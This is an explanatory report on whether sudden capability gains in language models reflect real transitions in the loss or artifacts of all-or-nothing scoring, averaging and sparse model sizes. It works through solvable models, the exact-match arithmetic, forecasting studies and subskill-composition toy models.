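# Solvable models of sudden capability gains: real transitions in the loss and jumps made by the metric

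## What is the difference between a sudden score and a sudden change in learning?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are often billions of numbers, to improve these predictions. Making a model larger or training it for longer usually improves its predictions steadily. But scores on some tasks stay near the level of guessing across a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply.

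Arithmetic is the usual example. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 models performed at roughly chance level on multi-digit addition at every size from 100 million to 13 billion weights, at which point performance jumped. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases and gave the definition that most later work uses. An ability is emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models could not have predicted it. On one arithmetic benchmark, GPT-3 began to improve at about 2·10²² training operations, while LaMDA, a Google model, did so only at about 10²³. On a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. OpenAI's researchers suspected the architecture or the training objective, but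 PaLM, a much larger Google model, later passed the test without the architectural change they had suggested.

One explanation is that a sudden jump in score reflects a sudden change in what the network has learned. Below some size, or before some point in training, the network lacks an internal procedure that the task needs. Beyond that point it has the procedure, and its errors really do drop.

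The other explanation is that the metric creates the suddenness. The model's errors shrink smoothly, but the scoring rule gives no credit for a near miss, so the score stays near zero until errors become rare. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this case in full. The effect is called metric-induced sharpness in this report.

Both sides have evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities that annotators had marked in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Wei and colleagues had warned that strict scoring could disguise gradual gains, but they thought this an incomplete explanation, partly because classification tasks also show jumps. That argument is weaker than it looks, since a classification task normally gives one point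 for the right choice and none for any other. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) offers stronger evidence. On two large sets of exam questions, the probability that models gave to the correct answer, a continuous quantity, also began to improve only once the models' general prediction error had fallen below a threshold. Even so, a bend in a continuous curve may not be a transition in the strict sense.

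### From the control parameter to the score

Loss is the measure of error that training reduces. For a language model, the per-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, averaged over tokens. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). At 0.9 the loss is 0.11, and at 1 it is zero. The loss changes continuously with the probability, whereas exact match gives an answer a score of 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise.

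The control parameter is whatever the experimenter varies: model size, number of examples, training time. A scaling law is an empirical formula for how the loss responds to it. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, write the standard form as

L(X) − L∞ = A·X^(−α)

where X is the control parameter, L∞ is a floor that no amount of X removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to data. Multiplying X by ten multiplies the loss above the floor by 10^(−α). With α = 0.1, for instance, that is a cut of about a fifth, and halving the excess takes roughly a thousandfold increase in X. The formula holds only over the range that someone has fitted, and it describes one family of models with one way of training them. Still, within such a range the curve is about as unsurprising as a curve can be.

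A reported score sits at the end of a chain:

control parameter → loss → scoring rule → average over questions and runs → reported score

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines an ability as a sequence of models, a distribution of questions and a scoring function, so changing the scoring function strictly means plotting a different ability. The word "loss" is also ambiguous. A scaling law normally describes the loss on general text, while a task score depends on the loss on the answers to that task. The general loss can fall smoothly even when the loss on one narrow task does not, because that task contributes very little to the total.

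The loss itself can drop suddenly. When it does, the network's errors on the task fall within a narrow range of the control parameter, and any reasonable scoring rule will show the drop.

A sudden jump can also come from the scoring rule. For example, a question with two options might be graded by whether the model puts more probability on the correct one. If that probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the loss on the question only falls from 0.71 to 0.67, a change too small to notice on a plot, but the grade goes from 0 to 1. Exact match has a similar effect on long answers, since one wrong token makes the whole answer count as wrong.

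Averaging is the least obvious source of distortion, and it can either hide a change in learning or make one appear. Zhao gives the example of a benchmark that is half easy questions and half hard ones. Suppose that, as models grow, accuracy on the easy half falls from 0.6 to 0.4 while accuracy on the hard half rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The overall score stays at 0.4, so the models appear to be learning nothing. When accuracy on the easy half stops falling, the overall score suddenly starts to rise, even though the hard half is only improving as it was before.

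Averaging over training runs can hide a jump. Each run starts from different random numbers, and if ten runs each jump from 0 to 1 at a different moment, their average rises gradually in steps of 0.1. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the dispute by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports this pattern in trained models. The distribution of scores across runs has two separate peaks, while the curve for all the runs together is gradual. An average of 0.5 could mean that every run scores 0.5 or that half the runs score 1 and the rest score 0, so we have to look at the individual runs to tell which is true.

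Coarse measurement makes gradual improvement look even more sudden. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will usually score zero on a 100-question test, so the test misses early improvement. The models tested can also be far apart in size. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to GPT-3 models at four sizes, and the largest two, with 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights, differ by a factor of 26. Almost any improvement across a gap that large will look sudden.

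### Transitions and crossovers

The strict notion of a sudden change comes from physics, where a phase is a state of matter with its own behavior and a phase transition is a change from one phase to another. Physicists track a transition with an order parameter, a single number that summarizes the state of the system and differs between phases. In a magnet, the order parameter is the magnetization, which is how much the microscopic magnets inside the metal line up.

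A learning system can have an order parameter too. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) treats a teacher-student model, in which one network, the teacher, generates data and another, the student, learns from them. The main order parameter, m, measures how far the student's internal patterns agree with the teacher's. Learning begins at the boundary between a phase where m is zero, meaning the student has learned nothing about the teacher, and one where m is positive. The model also has a phase in which the student settles into definite patterns unrelated to the teacher's. The choice of order parameter matters a good deal, because someone who checked only whether the student had settled on something would count this phase as success.

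In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps and two states compete. When ice melts, for example, the density changes abruptly from that of ice to that of water, with no intermediate substance, and both can exist in the same glass at the melting point. This competition can also delay the transition, so very clean, still water can stay liquid well below freezing until something disturbs it. Physicists call such a state metastable, meaning that the system is stuck in it even though a better state is available, and training can get stuck in the same way.

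In a second-order transition, the order parameter grows continuously from zero, so its curve has a kink instead of a jump. For example, an iron magnet loses its magnetization when heated to about 770 °C. As the iron cools below that temperature, the magnetization grows continuously from zero, but it still starts at a definite temperature. The onset of learning in the teacher-student model above appears to be a second-order transition.

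A crossover is a steep change without a jump or a kink. For example, heated glass softens over a few hundred degrees, and its viscosity falls by many powers of ten but passes through every value in between. Handbooks list a transition temperature for glass, but the number depends on the convention and the cooling rate. Physicists still argue over whether there is a hidden transition underneath, but the observed softening is smooth either way. Much of the difficulty with language models is that a crossover looks just like a transition when it is plotted on a compressed axis from a few data points.

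### Why no finite network truly jumps

Strictly speaking, no finite system has a phase transition. Kadanoff (2009) gives the argument in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*. In statistical physics, each possible arrangement c of a system, with energy H(c), has a probability proportional to e^(−H(c)/T) at temperature T. The sum of these terms over all arrangements is Z, and the system's thermodynamic behavior follows from the logarithm of Z. If the system is finite and each of its parts has finitely many states, Z is a finite sum of positive, smooth terms. Z is therefore positive and smooth, which makes its logarithm smooth too. A break can appear only when the sum has infinitely many terms. *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (2011) calls this old result the "extended singularity theorem". Even physicists took a while to accept it. Kadanoff recounts that at a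 meeting in 1937 the audience could not agree on whether the sum could explain a sharp transition, and the chairman put it to a vote.

A small calculation shows what remains of the distinction. Take N microscopic magnets, each pointing up or down, in a magnetic field of strength h, measured relative to the temperature. Suppose first that they are locked together, so that all point up or all point down. The two arrangements have weights e^(Nh) and e^(−Nh), and the average magnetization is

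(e^(Nh) − e^(−Nh)) / (e^(Nh) + e^(−Nh)) = tanh(Nh)

The magnetization is a smooth function of the field h for any number of locked magnets N. In a weak field of h = 0.01, ten locked magnets have a magnetization of 0.10, while a thousand have a magnetization of 1 to eight decimal places. As N grows, the curve approaches a step at h = 0.

If the magnets are unlocked, so that each responds only to the field, and each is made fifty times as strong, their average magnetization is tanh(50h) for any N. At the center, this curve is five times as steep as the curve for ten locked magnets, but it doesn't get steeper as N grows. Someone who compared the two systems only at N = 10 would mistake the unlocked magnets for the system with the transition.

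Neural networks are also finite, so Kadanoff's argument applies directly to models of learning in which the trained weights follow the same kind of probability law. A single training run needs a different argument. Training is usually idealized as a continuous downhill motion of the weights, in which case the loss changes continuously with time. If a finite network's score jumps discontinuously during such a run, the scoring rule causes the jump, as in the two-option question above.

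Calling a jump genuine is therefore a claim about what happens as the system grows. A loss transition is a change in the loss itself that becomes a jump or a kink in the large-size limit, the idealization in which the number of weights, and usually of examples, goes to infinity. Zhao similarly treats talk of phase transitions as merely qualitative until someone specifies an order parameter and a limit. Finite-size scaling tests for a loss transition by examining whether a steep change sharpens or stays rounded as the system grows.

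A plot of score against model size is poorly suited to testing whether a curve sharpens, because size is already the control parameter and the test needs a second quantity that can grow independently. Theorists usually solve this by using a ratio as the control parameter. In many teacher-student models, this ratio is the sample complexity, the number of training examples divided by the dimension of the problem. The dimension can then go to infinity while the ratio is held at any chosen value, so there is a definite answer to whether the curve sharpens.

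### What a solvable model can show

A solvable model is a learning problem simple enough that we can derive the loss or the order parameter as an explicit function of the control parameter, at least in the large-size limit. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points to a growing number of such models, including deep linear networks, which stack layers without the nonlinear steps of ordinary networks, and kernel methods, which learn only how to weight a fixed set of features.

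Physicists have worked this way for a century. The Ising model reduces a magnet to arrows that point up or down and interact only with their neighbors. Kadanoff explains that the model is meant to show when a transition is possible, not to describe any particular magnet accurately. Ising solved the model for arrows along a line and found no transition. Peierls and Griffiths later proved that arrows on an infinite flat grid do have one. The arrows and the rule between neighbors are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the arrangement, which would be hard to discover by observing magnets.

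A solved model of sudden capability gains can prove that a given mechanism is enough to produce a jump, and can show where the threshold is and what other signs should accompany the jump. It can also refute sweeping claims. If the loss provably jumps in even one model, then not every jump is an artifact of scoring. And a jump in the score can't be proof of a transition if the score also jumps in a model whose loss is provably smooth.

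A solvable model cannot show that a particular language model works the same way. The solved cases mostly have random data, one or two layers and an infinite limit, and *Position* (2026), a paper on the aims of machine learning research, criticizes this sort of theory in general for departing from frontier systems. Kadanoff defends simple models in physics by appealing to universality, the finding that many different materials share the same qualitative behavior, and sometimes the same numbers, near a transition. Experiments would have to establish whether trained networks share such behavior with their simplified models. Zhao's standard for a toy model seems right here. The model should predict a curve, not merely offer an analogy, because training the network and measuring it can show that a predicted curve is wrong.

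## How can smooth per-token improvement look like a jump in exact-match accuracy?

A model that gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 80% of the time gets the whole answer right only about 11% of the time, because 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11. At 90% accuracy per digit, it gets the whole answer right 35% of the time, and at 99%, it does so 90% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain sudden jumps in scores, with network size as the control parameter.

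### From per-token loss to exact match

Their model starts from a scaling law for the loss on the tokens of the answer. In slightly different notation from theirs, it is

ℓ(N) = (c/N)^a

where N is the number of weights, c is the size at which the loss equals 1, and a is a positive exponent. This loss has no floor, so a large enough network would make almost no errors. Schaeffer and colleagues chose a power law for illustration, and their argument needs only a loss that falls smoothly.

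Since the loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of the correct token is

p(N) = exp(−(c/N)^a)

If the answer has k tokens, and the network gets each one right independently with probability p, the chance of an exact match is

p^k = exp(−k(c/N)^a)

For comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues use the token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the network's answer into the correct one. If the errors are all replacements, this is just the number of wrong tokens, and its expected value is

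k(1 − p) = k(1 − exp(−(c/N)^a))

At a fixed per-token error rate, the number of wrong tokens grows linearly with the length k, while exact-match accuracy falls exponentially with k. The table shows an example with a = 0.5, chosen to keep the numbers round.

| Size N, in multiples of c | Loss per token | Per-token accuracy p | Exact match, 10 tokens | Exact match, 100 tokens | Wrong tokens out of 100 |
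|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.00005 | 0.000 | 63 |
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.729 | 0.042 | 0.000 | 27 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.00005 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.969 | 0.729 | 0.042 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.969 | 0.729 | 0.3 |

As the network grows from c to 100c, the number of wrong tokens in a 100-token answer falls from 63 to fewer than 10. Exact-match accuracy stays near zero, since even at 100c the network gets the whole answer right only once in 22,000 attempts. The next hundredfold increase in size removes another eight or nine wrong tokens and raises exact-match accuracy to 37%.

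### How steep is the rise?

The model also determines how sharp the rise is, and the answer is a little surprising. What follows is a derivation from the power-law model, not a measurement on trained networks. Setting exact match equal to some level q and solving for the size gives

N_q = c · (k / ln(1/q))^(1/a)

The ratio of the size at 90% accuracy to the size at 10% is therefore

N₉₀ / N₁₀ = (ln 10 / ln(10/9))^(1/a) ≈ 21.9^(1/a)

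and the length k has canceled. With a = 1, the rise from 10% to 90% takes a 22-fold increase in size. With a = 0.5 it takes a factor of about 480, whether the answer has ten tokens or a hundred. A longer answer multiplies every size on the curve by the same amount, so on a logarithmic size axis the curve slides to the right without getting steeper. The slide is visible in the table, where the numbers for 100 tokens are those for 10 tokens moved down two rows.

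*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to training compute and identifies the curve as a Gompertz function, a lopsided S-shape, of the logarithm of compute. Plotted against size, the curve climbs fastest when exact match is at 37%, at a rate of 0.85a per tenfold increase in size. This rate doesn't depend on k either.

The result does not depend on the exact form of the loss. Suppose instead that the odds of getting a token right grow as a power of model size N, so that p = 1/(1 + (c/N)^a). With a = 1, raising exact-match accuracy from 10% to 90% requires increasing N by a factor of 81 for a one-token answer, 24 for ten tokens and 22 for a hundred. Making the answer longer sharpens the curve at first but soon has almost no further effect.

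Plotted against per-token accuracy p, the rise in exact match gets narrower as the answer length k grows. For k = 10, exact match goes from 10% to 90% as p goes from 0.794 to 0.990, a width of about 0.195. For k = 100, p goes from 0.977 to 0.999, a width of about 0.022. The width is roughly 2.2/k. Zhao and Ren describe the same effect with the slope, which is r·p^(r−1) for an r-step task and approaches r as p approaches 1. Longer answers therefore jump more sharply when the horizontal axis is per-token accuracy, but hardly more sharply when it is the logarithm of size.

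Nearly all published plots use a logarithmic size axis. On that axis, the model's per-token accuracy, which is the exact-match curve for k = 1, rises just as steeply as the curve for long answers. Long answers look much more sudden because per-token accuracy is already above 0.95 and leveling off at the sizes where exact-match accuracy on a 100-token answer starts to rise. Guessing adds to the contrast. A network that has not learned addition still gets about one digit in ten right, which hides the bottom of the single-digit curve. It guesses a full ten-digit answer correctly only once in ten billion attempts, so the long flat stretch before the rise stays visible.

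The width formula also shows that exact-match scoring can't fully explain the jump. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that, at the usual scaling exponent for language-model loss, halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute. That corresponds to an exponent a of about 0.15, at which the rise from 10% to 90% would take roughly a 500-million-fold increase in compute, too gradual to look like a jump. For the same rise to fit into the 26-fold gap between the two largest GPT-3 models, a would have to be at least 0.95. Exact match can account for the long flat stretch, but a steep climb also requires the loss on the answer tokens to fall much faster than the loss on general text usually does. That fall can be smooth, but it is a result of learning that the scoring rule doesn't explain.

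### Correlated errors and a loss floor

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not independent. But Zhao and Ren define p as the chance of getting the next step right given that all the earlier steps were right. With this definition, the chain rule of probability gives the product without assuming independence. Language-model losses already have this form, because the usual way to compute the loss on an answer is to show the network the correct earlier tokens and have it predict the next one. If a network samples each token according to its probabilities, its chance of producing a particular answer is exactly e raised to minus the sum of these per-token losses.

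If p is instead the share of correct tokens in finished answers, exact-match accuracy also depends on whether token errors are independent. Suppose a 100-token answer consists of ten equal blocks, and the network gets each block either entirely right or entirely wrong. With 95% of tokens correct, independent token errors would give an exact match of 0.6%, but the blocks give 60%, as if the answer had only ten tokens. On a logarithmic size axis, this shifts the curve to the left without changing its width.

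Errors can also cluster because some questions are harder than others, and this does change the width. Each question has its own c, and the test score is an average of curves that rise at different network sizes. If half of the ten-token questions need networks 10,000 times larger than the other half, the score in the example with a = 0.5 climbs to about 45%, stalls, and climbs again. A more even spread of difficulties gives one long, gentle rise.

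A loss floor limits how high the score can go. If the loss is ℓ₀ + (c/N)^a, exact match becomes

exp(−kℓ₀) · exp(−k(c/N)^a)

and the first factor is a ceiling. A floor of only 0.01 per token caps exact match at 90% for ten tokens and at 37% for a hundred. The rise from a tenth to nine tenths of the ceiling still takes a factor of 21.9^(1/a).

Whether such a floor exists depends on the task. An addition problem has one correct answer, so the floor should be close to zero. A programming problem has many correct answers, and even a single answer can be split into tokens in several ways. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, note that GPT-4's vocabulary allows three different token sequences for the string "123". The loss on one reference solution will therefore have a floor, but that floor does not limit accuracy in the same way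 if the grader accepts any working program. The loss on general text should not be used in the formula, since much of it reflects how unpredictable people's writing is.

### Step-like scores, small tests and missing sizes

Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the correct option has the highest probability, so the score on each question jumps from 0 to 1 when the correct option becomes the most probable. The score on a whole test is the share of questions that have made this jump, so how steeply it rises depends on how similar the questions are. If the probability of the correct option rises from 0.45 to 0.55 on every question of a two-option test, the grade goes from 0 to 100%, while the squared error of the probability falls only from 0.30 to 0.20. This squared error is the two-option form of the Brier score, a standard continuous measure for probability forecasts.

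Exact match can have steps of this kind too. Evaluators often make the network output its most probable token at every position instead of sampling. The correct token is then always chosen once its probability exceeds 0.5, so a network that gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 at every position gets a perfect score, even on a long answer. The formula p^k applies to sampling, and Schaeffer and colleagues tested both methods.

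With more than two options, the grade also depends on how the network divides the remaining probability among the wrong ones. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed individual questions through each step of the scoring, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they counted only the probability on the listed options, that share fell to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, and switching to accuracy weakened the link further. This qualifies the 2023 argument, which had used the Brier score as its smooth alternative. A continuous score can remove the jump and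 still be hard to predict, because predicting it also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers.

The model also shows how much of the early rise a small test misses. A network with exact-match probability A scores zero on a test of n questions with probability (1 − A)^n, so correct answers start to appear when A is around 1/n. In the power-law model this happens at the size

N = c · (k / ln n)^(1/a)

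which depends on n only through its logarithm. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 makes the first correct answers appear in networks that are smaller by a factor of 2^(1/a), or 4 if a = 0.5. A hundred times as much testing therefore gives a fairly short advance warning.

Hu and colleagues detect smaller improvements on the same questions by sampling many answers to each. Their method, PassUntil, has the network answer a question repeatedly until one or two answers pass, and it estimates the success rate as passes divided by attempts. With up to 100,000 attempts per question, they could measure success rates of about 1 in 100,000. The method doesn't work for multiple choice, where lucky guesses hide such small improvements.

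Widely spaced model sizes can make a gradual rise look sudden, but they also weaken the evidence for smooth improvement. The plot has only four GPT-3 sizes, so a line through the edit distances may look smooth but could easily miss a kink.

### The evidence of 2023

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. They scored the same answers from GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training, by both exact match and token edit distance. Exact-match performance jumped as model size increased when the answer had four or five digits, while token edit distance improved steadily. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^k implies.

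The last two results are more informative because they concern exact match itself. In arithmetic, a network can lower its edit distance by learning how long the answer should be and what its first digit is likely to be, without getting any closer to carrying correctly. Smooth improvement in edit distance therefore doesn't show that the network learned addition gradually.

Their second test used the published results on BIG-Bench. They applied an existing "emergence score", which divides the total change in performance by the typical change between neighboring model sizes, so one large step among small ones gives a high score. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a separate list of cases that Wei had annotated by hand, 4 of the 39 did. The figure of more than 92% of cases falling under two scoring rules, multiple-choice grade and exact match, comes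 from this list. It would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two rules, since both are very common.

Schaeffer et al. could rescore LaMDA's answers with a different metric because the answers were public. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, its Brier score improved without a jump. They also warned that with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, some would look emergent by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, although their own figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000, which is still large enough for the warning to hold.

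In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where researchers had not reported any. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, on small photographs. The average rebuilding error fell smoothly as the networks got larger, but the number of images with an error below a fixed cutoff rose sharply. They got a similar result with a network that reads handwritten digits when they gave it credit only for reading every digit in a group correctly, and again with transformers that classify handwritten characters.

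These experiments show that a scoring rule can make a real network's score jump while its errors shrink smoothly. They can't establish that this happened in any particular language model. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that the reported cases of emergent abilities were probably artifacts of the analysis, but they explicitly did not claim that language models lack such abilities.

### Can a smooth score forecast exact match?

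Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that exact match is often what we want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is arbitrary and unhelpful. Wei agreed that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could predict a larger model's exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Hu and colleagues similarly object that switching to a smooth metric doesn't explain the rise in the score of interest.

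Wei also defended the plots. The logarithmic axis reflects how developers scale their models, and the spike is still there on a linear axis. Testing more model sizes might well reveal a continuous curve, but the small models would still form a flat line, and extending that line would not predict the rise. Wei then pointed to a BIG-Bench task on transliteration with the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss itself has a large kink that no scoring rule can explain. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports sudden jumps in the probability of the correct token during training.

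The power-law model does offer an answer to the point about flat lines. Taking logarithms of exact match twice gives

ln(−ln A) = ln k + a·ln c − a·ln N

which is a straight line in the logarithm of size. Points that all look like zero on an ordinary plot fall on a sloping line here, and the line can be extended, provided that the test is fine enough to measure A at all.

Hu and colleagues tried this by training networks of 30 million to 1.5 billion weights and using them to predict the scores of one with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and measured 5.990%. To get this close, they fitted each question separately and used the loss on the reference solution for questions that were too hard to measure directly, so a smooth quantity did help to predict a strict one. This was the best of their four predictions, and the worst, for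 guessing a film from emoji, was 19% too high. The test was also not very demanding, because the target network was only 1.6 times as large as the biggest one in the fit.

On five of eight tasks that required learning an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt, performance accelerated relative to the straight line. Exact match by itself doesn't produce this acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if different steps of an answer improve at different power-law rates, the slowest step eventually dominates and progress slows relative to the line. They suggest that larger networks switch to a second, better internal mechanism, though they describe their own check of this idea as superficial. A mix of easy and hard questions could also cause the acceleration, because progress slows after the network has mastered the easy ones and speeds up again when it starts to solve the hard ones. Hu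 and colleagues assumed that difficulty varied little within these tasks, which had only 20 questions each.

A larger study at Apple supports the same formula on ordinary benchmarks. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion weights and fitted accuracy Q as a function of training compute C:

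−ln Q = A / C^α

Here A is a fitted constant, and the formula is the exact-match curve with compute in place of size. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores zero, and they give a variant with a lower ceiling for benchmarks that contain faulty questions. Their extrapolations, to as much as 6.7 times the compute, were off by 2 percentage points on average over twelve benchmarks, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

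Several of the twelve benchmarks are multiple choice, so their scores don't arise from anything like p^k, and the good fit is not evidence that token errors multiply. Krajewski and colleagues say they have no mechanism for their formula. They also fitted only models at least 5 points above chance, and found that extrapolation becomes reliable only beyond a compute threshold that differs by task. They can therefore forecast how a rise will continue, whereas Wei had asked for a forecast of when it will begin.

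Wei had suggested making such forecasts in two stages, first predicting the larger model's loss and then converting it into accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues compared two versions of this method with their direct fit. The two-stage versions had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points, against 1.5 for the direct fit. They attribute the larger errors to the second stage amplifying errors from the first. Researchers are still working on indirect methods. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses token-level measures such as the margin between a model's top two choices, and describes related work that extrapolates losses from one dataset to another over a roughly twentyfold increase in compute.

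Fogelson and colleagues consider which score suits which use. When errors are rare, the chance of a wrong answer is about k times the per-token loss, so each tenfold reduction in errors, or extra "nine" of reliability, requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Progress appears to stop as accuracy reaches its 100% ceiling, but the number of nines can keep growing. They contrast an engineer who checks an AI agent's code at regular intervals, and cares about accuracy on tasks of a fixed length, with one who wants the longest task the agent can complete at a tolerable error rate. In the power-law model, the answer length at which a network succeeds half the time is 0.69·(N/c)^a, so by the second engineer's measure the same network improves as a power law, without a flat stretch or a jump.

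In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the blog Windows on Theory, computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that improvement can be both smooth and sudden, depending on what is measured. As an athlete trains, the height she can jump increases steadily, but her chance of clearing a one-meter hurdle rises sharply. The sharp rise is real if clearing the hurdle is what counts. Many reasoning tasks are similar because one wrong step can ruin everything after it. Barak adds that we often don't know the steps in a real task, especially before anyone has solved it. In that case, even a perfect forecast of the loss may not tell us which new tasks a model with ten times the compute will be able to do.

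## When does combining subskills give a smooth rise, and when a true threshold?

Exact match over tokens is one case of a task that needs several subskills and fails if any one of them fails. The score on such a task can rise smoothly or have a true threshold, depending on how the subskills combine. If the task only needs every subskill to work, the success probabilities multiply. If the model must connect two pieces of knowledge through a chain of links, success depends on whether a chain exists. In a large random network, long chains appear at a definite point.

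### All subskills at once

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, give a toy model of the first case. A task needs n subskills. In each training step the network learns each missing subskill with probability p, independently of the others, and it never forgets one. After t steps it still lacks a given subskill with probability (1−p)^t, so it has all n with probability

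P = (1 − (1−p)^t)^n

The shape of this curve is easier to see if we write (1−p)^t as e^(−λt), where λ = −ln(1−p), which is close to p when p is small. For large n, P is then very nearly exp(−n·e^(−λt)). Solving for the time at which P reaches a level q gives

t_q ≈ (ln n − ln ln(1/q)) / λ

The number of subskills enters only through ln n, which is the same for every level q. It therefore cancels from the time that P takes to rise from 10% to 90%:

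t₉₀ − t₁₀ ≈ ln(21.9) / λ ≈ 3.08 / λ

The table shows the exact values for p = 0.01.

| Subskills n | First step with P ≥ 10% | First step with P ≥ 90% | Length of the rise | Rise divided by wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 230 | 219 | 20 |
| 10 | 158 | 454 | 296 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 377 | 683 | 306 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 605 | 912 | 307 | 0.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,292 | 1,599 | 307 | 0.24 |

Doubling the number of subskills delays the whole curve by ln 2/λ, or about 69 steps here, but hardly changes its steepness, because the rise always happens as the network learns the last few subskills. The rise looks sharper only relative to the longer wait before it. For large n, the network is missing 2.3 subskills on average when P is 10% and 0.1 when P is 90%, whether n is a hundred or a million.

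The exact-match calculation also gave 21.9, because the curve is the same, with time in place of the logarithm of network size. In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) prove the same scaling rule as for exact match: requiring k parts at once multiplies the scale needed by k^(1/α), where α is the power-law exponent. They also tested several language models on answers with multiple fields, all of which had to be right. The exact score stayed near zero until a single system crossed the threshold, while a graded score rose smoothly.

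Taking minus the logarithm of P turns the product into a sum over subskills:

−ln P = −ln p₁(t) − ln p₂(t) − … − ln p_n(t)

where p_i(t) is the chance that subskill i works at time t. A finite sum of smooth terms is smooth, so this quantity has no jump or kink. With a hundred subskills and p = 0.01, it falls from 14.4 to 5.0 between steps 200 and 300, while the success rate stays below 1%. Between steps 400 and 500 it falls only from 1.8 to 0.66, but the success rate climbs from 16% to 52%.

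However, P is an average over training runs. In the toy model each subskill arrives all at once, so in any single run joint success jumps from 0 to 1 when the last one arrives. Within the model, that jump is a real change in ability, but real networks may not learn single skills so abruptly. If each p_i is instead one network's gradually improving accuracy on subskill i, the same product gives a smooth curve for that network.

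Okawa and colleagues compared the toy model with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each image showed a circle or triangle that was red or blue and large or small. The networks trained on four of the eight combinations and then had to draw the others. They drew combinations one property away from the training set correctly from about the 20th pass through the data. The ability to draw the small blue triangle, two properties away, appeared suddenly around the 40th. The average accuracy over the three properties rose smoothly, which Okawa and colleagues call deceptive because the network could not yet draw that combination.

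This experiment gives the toy model only limited support. Okawa and colleagues defined accuracy as the product of three classifiers' probabilities, so the multiplication was part of the metric. Multiplying three factors also makes a curve only modestly steeper. The separate curves for the subskills show that the network was slow to learn to change the color, which delayed joint success. When one subskill lags far behind the others, the product closely follows it and rises suddenly only if that subskill does.

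### Tuples of skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, reach a similar scaling rule without multiplying probabilities. They represent language as a graph with skills on one side and pieces of text on the other. Each piece needs k skills, drawn at random, and multiple-choice questions test whether a model understands it. Competence on a skill is the model's success rate on the pieces that need it. Competence on a tuple, meaning a pair or larger group of skills, is the success rate on pieces that need all the skills in it.

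Nobody knows how a model's mistakes are distributed over the text, so the theory assumes nothing about where they fall. If the model makes mistakes on a fraction θ of the text pieces, a counting argument for random graphs shows that only a few skills can have an error rate much higher than θ. This gives guarantees of the form "at least 80% of skills have an error rate of at most 16%", where the numbers depend on θ and k.

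To extend this to tuples, Arora and Goyal glue random pieces of text into groups of k′. A glued piece needs k′·k skills, which we can regard as k random k′-tuples, and it contains a mistake up to k′ times as often as a single piece. If further scaling divides the loss by k′, glued pieces have the error rate that single pieces had before, and the guarantee for k′-tuples is the same as the earlier one for single skills. If a tenfold increase in scale halves the excess loss above the floor, pairs of skills reach the earlier level of single skills after one tenfold increase, and groups of four after two. In general, scale has to grow by a factor of k′^(1/α), with α about 0.3, which is the same rule as for exact match.

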